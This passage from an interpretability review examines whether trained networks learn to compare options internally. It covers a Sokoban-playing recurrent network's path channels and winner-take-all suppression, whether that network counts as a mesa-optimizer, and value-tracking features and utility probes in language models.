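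The requirement for separate evaluations still applies in a weaker form. The network must represent at least two alternatives for the same decision, such as moves, plans or threats, along with something that bears on which is better. This excludes the thermostat, which measures one temperature against one setting and represents nothing about whether "up" or "down" is better. The later signal must depend on both alternatives, though it need not be a subtraction. If the processing of one alternative never depends on the other before the built-in formulas apply, there is no comparison inside the network, however loosely one defines comparison.

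The requirements for interventions and untrained controls should stay just as strict if the mechanism is messy, because experimenters can still predict and test its effects, even though these can vary in size and between situations. A network might compare moves in quiet positions but select a learned move without comparison in familiar ones. If so, experimenters should report how often, and in which positions, changing an evaluation changes the choice, instead of asking whether the network compares at all.

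These two requirements also matter more as the others are relaxed. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that attention already narrows many options down to a few, so almost any transformer contains signals that depend on several parts of its input. Interventions are needed to show that such a signal helps choose between alternatives, and a comparison with untrained copies is needed to show that training is responsible for it.

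## Has a selection mechanism that nobody built in been found?

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban contains a good candidate for such a mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced how this network settles on one route for a box when two are open. They found learned weights through which each route suppresses the other. When they removed those weights, the network kept both routes.

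### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Each level here has four boxes in an 8-by-8 playing area. Solving the level earns 10 points and pushing a box onto a target earns 1. Pushing a box off a target loses 1 point, and every step loses 0.1, so a longer solution earns less.

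The network is a DRC(3,3), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. The layers are recurrent, meaning they carry activity from one run to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. A small final network turns the last layer's activity into a policy over the four directions and a state value. The DRC learned by an actor-critic method over two billion steps of play. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, so any search or comparison in its layers must have come from training.

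### Plans that probes can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found earlier evidence of planning in a network of this design, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to predict, for each square of a level, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not. The simplest probes, which used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, did far better than probes given the level itself, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a simple probe could not read off the board.

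The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues also steered the agent by altering the plans inside the network.

The decoded plans have one answer per square, so they can't show two directions competing on the same square. A comparison would produce this change of route, but a network that held one plan at a time and replaced it when it failed would produce the same arrows. To tell these apart, researchers have to find two rival routes in the network at the same moment.

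### Where the network keeps its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues examined each channel separately instead of training probes on all of them together. They call 59 of the 96 "path channels" because they mark future movements. A box-down channel, for example, is highly active on a square if the agent is going to push a box down from there. Other path channels mark the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

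Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had built up over earlier steps. They replaced the group's activity with what the network produces from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This leaves quick calculations intact but removes anything that took longer to develop.

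| Channels with their memory erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they involve the same number of channels. Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels according to their labels. They did this at 10,000 points in play and counted how often it worked.

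| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that feed the output | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels one stage earlier | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using an earlier probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about comparison because they come from channels that hold an action the network has already chosen. Editing the last stage before the output would change the action in almost any network. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative because those channels hold the plan several stages earlier. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moments when it was. These results are good evidence that the agent acts on the plan in the path channels, but they don't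 show how the network chose that plan.

### How one route wins

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. The network's choice develops as follows:

1. On the first run through the layers, the beginnings of both routes are already visible. On the box's own square, the box-down and box-right channels have similar activity.
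2. Small grids of learned weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen each route a little at a time. They work forward from the box and backward from the target, in straight lines and around corners. Other signals stop a route when it reaches a target or an obstacle.
3. On each square, further learned weights let every direction strengthen itself and weaken the other directions. Down is slightly stronger, so it loses less than right does, and its lead grows.
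4. Within the first two steps, the box-right activity on the box's square has died away. The plan extension kernels carry the result along the rest of the route.
5. The agent-movement channels copy the surviving route, and the next-action channels pick out its first move.

Taufeeque and colleagues then set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, so the suppression in the third step depends on those weights.

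A simplified version with invented numbers shows why these weights matter. In each round, a direction's new activity is 1.2 times its previous activity minus 0.4 times its rival's. The last two columns show the same calculation without the subtraction.

| Round | Down | Right | Down, no suppression | Right, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
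| 2 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

When the activities for down and right suppress each other, the gap between them grows by 60% each round, and right's activity soon disappears. Without suppression, right's activity stays at 90% of down's. Models of choice in the brain include the same mutual inhibition. In the network, it works as a winner-take-all mechanism, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as an approximation of argmax.

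### Measured against the requirements

Of the requirements, the network best meets the one that evaluations of at least two options appear before the output. Both routes are active in the recurrent layers at once, including the one the network later rejects. The output format doesn't supply these options. The outputs are the agent's four possible steps, whereas the options are routes for a box, and no output stands for "push the box down first". To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, and it may first have to walk in another direction to get there.

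A later signal must also depend on both options, and the weights show directly that it does. Each direction's next activity includes a negative contribution from the competing directions, and removing the weights removes this effect. A fixed formula such as softmax could not produce it, because the functions inside this network's layers act on each number separately, so one direction can lower another only through the trained weights that connect their channels.

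Taufeeque and colleagues followed the weights through training, which does part of the job of an untrained control. For the first 10 million steps, the relevant weights were close to zero, and such pattern as they had was the reverse of a winner-take-all. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction strengthened itself and weakened the others. Their measure of this change is

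(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another. The measure equals 1 whenever the first is positive and the second is negative. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 score 1, and so do weights of 0.5 and −0.2, which is roughly where training ended. The sudden rise at 19 million steps therefore dates the arrangement of the weights and not their strength, which kept growing long afterwards.

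The same arrangement turned up in four more networks that started from different random weights, though Taufeeque and colleagues say in one place that "most" of the networks have it and in another that "all" do. They demonstrated the effect of zeroing the weights on the original network, so the evidence for the other four is the pattern of their weights. Still, with five separate training runs, the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

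The requirement of a stable code for value is harder to judge. A box-down signal has the same effect on every square, but this comes from the design, because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere. The code differs slightly between directions, because the network strengthens down more than right, which is how it breaks ties.

In the simplified version, an exact tie would never end if the weights were equal. If down's own weight is 1.25 instead of 1.2, down wins every tie and some contests in which it starts behind. Right must then start more than about 6% ahead to win, so it wins when it starts at 0.50 and down starts at 0.45, but loses when down starts at 0.48.

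A biased mechanism can still be comparing options, as long as the evidence can overcome the bias. But the bias complicates one of the tests, in which an experimenter raises all the evaluations equally and checks that the choice stays the same. If the experimenter added 0.5 to both sides of the contest that right wins, the activities would be 1.00 and 0.95. Right's lead would shrink to 5%, and down would win. A network could fail this test and still be comparing, so the experimenter would have to measure the bias first.

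### Changing the case for one route

The closest thing to a test in which researchers change the evaluation of one option comes from a larger, 20-by-20 level. As the network extended a route backward from the target, it reached a junction. The weights for continuing straight are much larger than those for turning, so the straight branch won at first. That branch eventually ran into a wall, where the activity became strongly negative. The negative activity spread back to the junction and weakened the winning direction, and the other branch, which led to the correct solution, took over.

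When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed branch and planned a route through the wall. They also changed which branch survived by changing the support for one branch, as they had predicted from their account of the mechanism.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. Across 512 levels, it stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. This is weaker evidence than the single example because it measures whether part of a plan survives, not which of two routes wins. The success rate was also lower in the short-term channels, where the winner-take-all operates. They suggest this is because negative activity in those channels also comes from the winner-take-all itself and from rules of thumb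 that avoid dead ends. If so, many of the short-term cases were not examples of backtracking.

Overall, the Sokoban network meets the requirements for learned comparison better than any of the chess networks or the maze network with LSTM gates. The main weakness in the evidence is that it lacks measurements of how much one route's activity must change to reverse the choice, and how often such a change works across ordinary levels.

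### Are the activations action values?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function. They also call the channels a value function, but they don't mean the network's value head. The comparison to a Q function has some basis, because a box-down activation on a square concerns a particular action in a particular situation. Positive activity also spreads from targets and negative activity from obstacles, much as value iteration spreads the value of a goal across a map. The winner-take-all mechanism then usually selects the direction with the higher activity.

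But an action value is an amount of expected reward, and the activations don't behave like one. Every step lowers the total reward by 0.1, so a route of 13 pushes should be worth about 0.6 less than a route of 7, even before any discounting. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network this choice, starting it with both routes already in its memory, each two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, but the network kept the longer one and deleted the shorter one.

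The longer route won because the plan extension kernels delivered it to the target with higher activity. When Taufeeque and colleagues left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won. In normal play, the network starts with no routes in memory and extends them a few squares at a time, so the shorter route usually connects first and has time to suppress the longer one. The network's preference for short routes therefore comes from timing, and no activation has to represent how long a route is.

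The network does compare activations. In the experiment with two squares missing from each route, both routes arrived and the stronger one won, which counts against a pure race, where the first to arrive would win however strong the others were. The activations measure something like how well established a route is at that moment, which is much less than an action value. This is still enough for learned comparison in the weaker sense, which requires only that the compared quantity bear on which option is better. In ordinary levels it does, because a route that connects early is usually short and a route with negative activity is usually blocked.

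Taufeeque and colleagues also conjecture that the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels, because more squares mean more steps and a lower return. If they are right, the network has information about length in the value head, which doesn't choose its actions, but not in the mechanism that picks the route. The value head would then be measuring the length of a route that the mechanism had already picked, and it could be accurate without comparing any routes itself.

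An experiment could test the conjecture. If someone zeroes the inhibitory weights and runs the network on the level with two equal routes, both routes stay active, so the number of active squares should go up. A value head that counts squares should then give the level a lower value, even though the level is no harder.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues state that their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a concrete example but describe what they found more cautiously, as "sort of a value function". They published the work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a title that no longer mentions search or a value function.

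Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for the search is fairly strong, since the network extends several partial routes, abandons the ones that fail and selects among the rest. It differs from a textbook search because the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a series of moves.

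It is more doubtful that the network has an explicit objective. Short solutions earn more reward, and the network usually finds them, but its preference for them is implicit in how fast signals travel. It explicitly represents something closer to "this direction leads to a target". One could call that an objective, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network's values differ from its training reward in a harmless way. But if a preference implicit in signal timing counts as an explicit objective, the word "explicitly" in the definition excludes little.

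The group made a similar claim based on the agent's behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agent often paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network extra time to compute. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the forum post that announced these results, adds that 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappear if the network gets time to compute before it moves. The post presents the network as a mesa-optimizer that others can study.

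One reader asked how anyone knew that the network used the extra time to search, since it might instead extract more and more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The later work on route extension and backtracking answers this well. Another reader accepted that the network seems to plan but doubted that it would behave like a utility maximizer. The experiment with the longer route somewhat supports that doubt, though it used a starting state that would hardly ever arise in play.

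A network can also qualify as a learned optimizer, on a loose definition, without ever having compared two workable solutions. An earlier project at FAR AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban work, studied a network that solves mazes by filling in dead ends until only the solution is left. The post about it, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. These mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two points, and the network never has to choose between two routes that work.

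Taufeeque and colleagues studied only one network design on one game, Sokoban, and 21 of the network's 96 channels have no known function. They can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which is also a choice between options. A small, apparently irrelevant change to a level, such as moving the agent one square, sometimes changes the route the network picks.

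Jenner et al. and Cruz found look-ahead in Leela's chess network, but it would count as comparison only if the network also had a learned selection stage like the one in the Sokoban network.

### Values of particular options in language models

Researchers have also found signals in language models that track the value of particular options. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. In each round, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward that depended on both choices. It played 30 rounds, with all earlier rounds in its prompt, and often learned the best choices although its weights never changed. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a model based only on immediate rewards.

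Demircan and colleagues then broke down Llama's internal activity into simpler features. Some features correlated with the action values of the Q-learning model. Others correlated with its temporal-difference error, which is how far the Q-learning target was above or below the current estimate. The feature that best matched this error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. Switching that feature off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Forcing it to a strongly negative value also made later features track the action values less closely.

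This is evidence that something like an error signal matters for how Llama learns from its prompt, but not that Llama compares options. The error concerns a single action, and the maximum in its target comes from the Q-learning model that the researchers fitted, so a feature can correlate with the error even if Llama never finds a maximum.

The features that track action values partly meet the first requirement, because Llama has no output layer for the values of the game's actions. But action values change gradually over the rounds, which can produce accidental correlations, as it did with the simulated neurons. Demircan and colleagues partly address this with a second task, in which Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid. Llama's features correlated best with the values those agents had used, and less with values learned from random rewards.

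The experiments don't meet the requirement about changing a single evaluation, because disabling the error signal disturbs the learning of every value at once. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which circuits produce these features.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of learning. They gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which one the model preferred. They asked in both orders, to average out any preference for the first or second position. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

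P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the means are 1.2 and 0.7 and each variance is 0.125, the gap of 0.5 is one standard deviation of the difference, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The utilities fitted larger models' preferences better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic (x over y, y over z, and z over x). Some set of action values always fits a softmax policy, but a single scale would not have fitted cyclic preferences, so this result is more informative. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

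Consistent choices don't show how a model makes them, so the internal evidence matters more. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it processed that outcome alone. In large models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The same probe works for many outcomes, which suggests a common scale and so partly satisfies the second requirement.

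But the probe reads one outcome at a time, so the subtraction happens in the researchers' formula. The result doesn't show that both utilities are present when the model reads a question with two options, or that anything in the model depends on their difference. The probes may also be picking up something simpler than utility, such as how pleasant a description sounds. An untrained control would be especially useful, as it was for the probes on BERT.

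In a stronger experiment, researchers would use questions that contain both options, change only the activity that encodes the second option's utility, and check whether the first answer's pre-softmax score falls.
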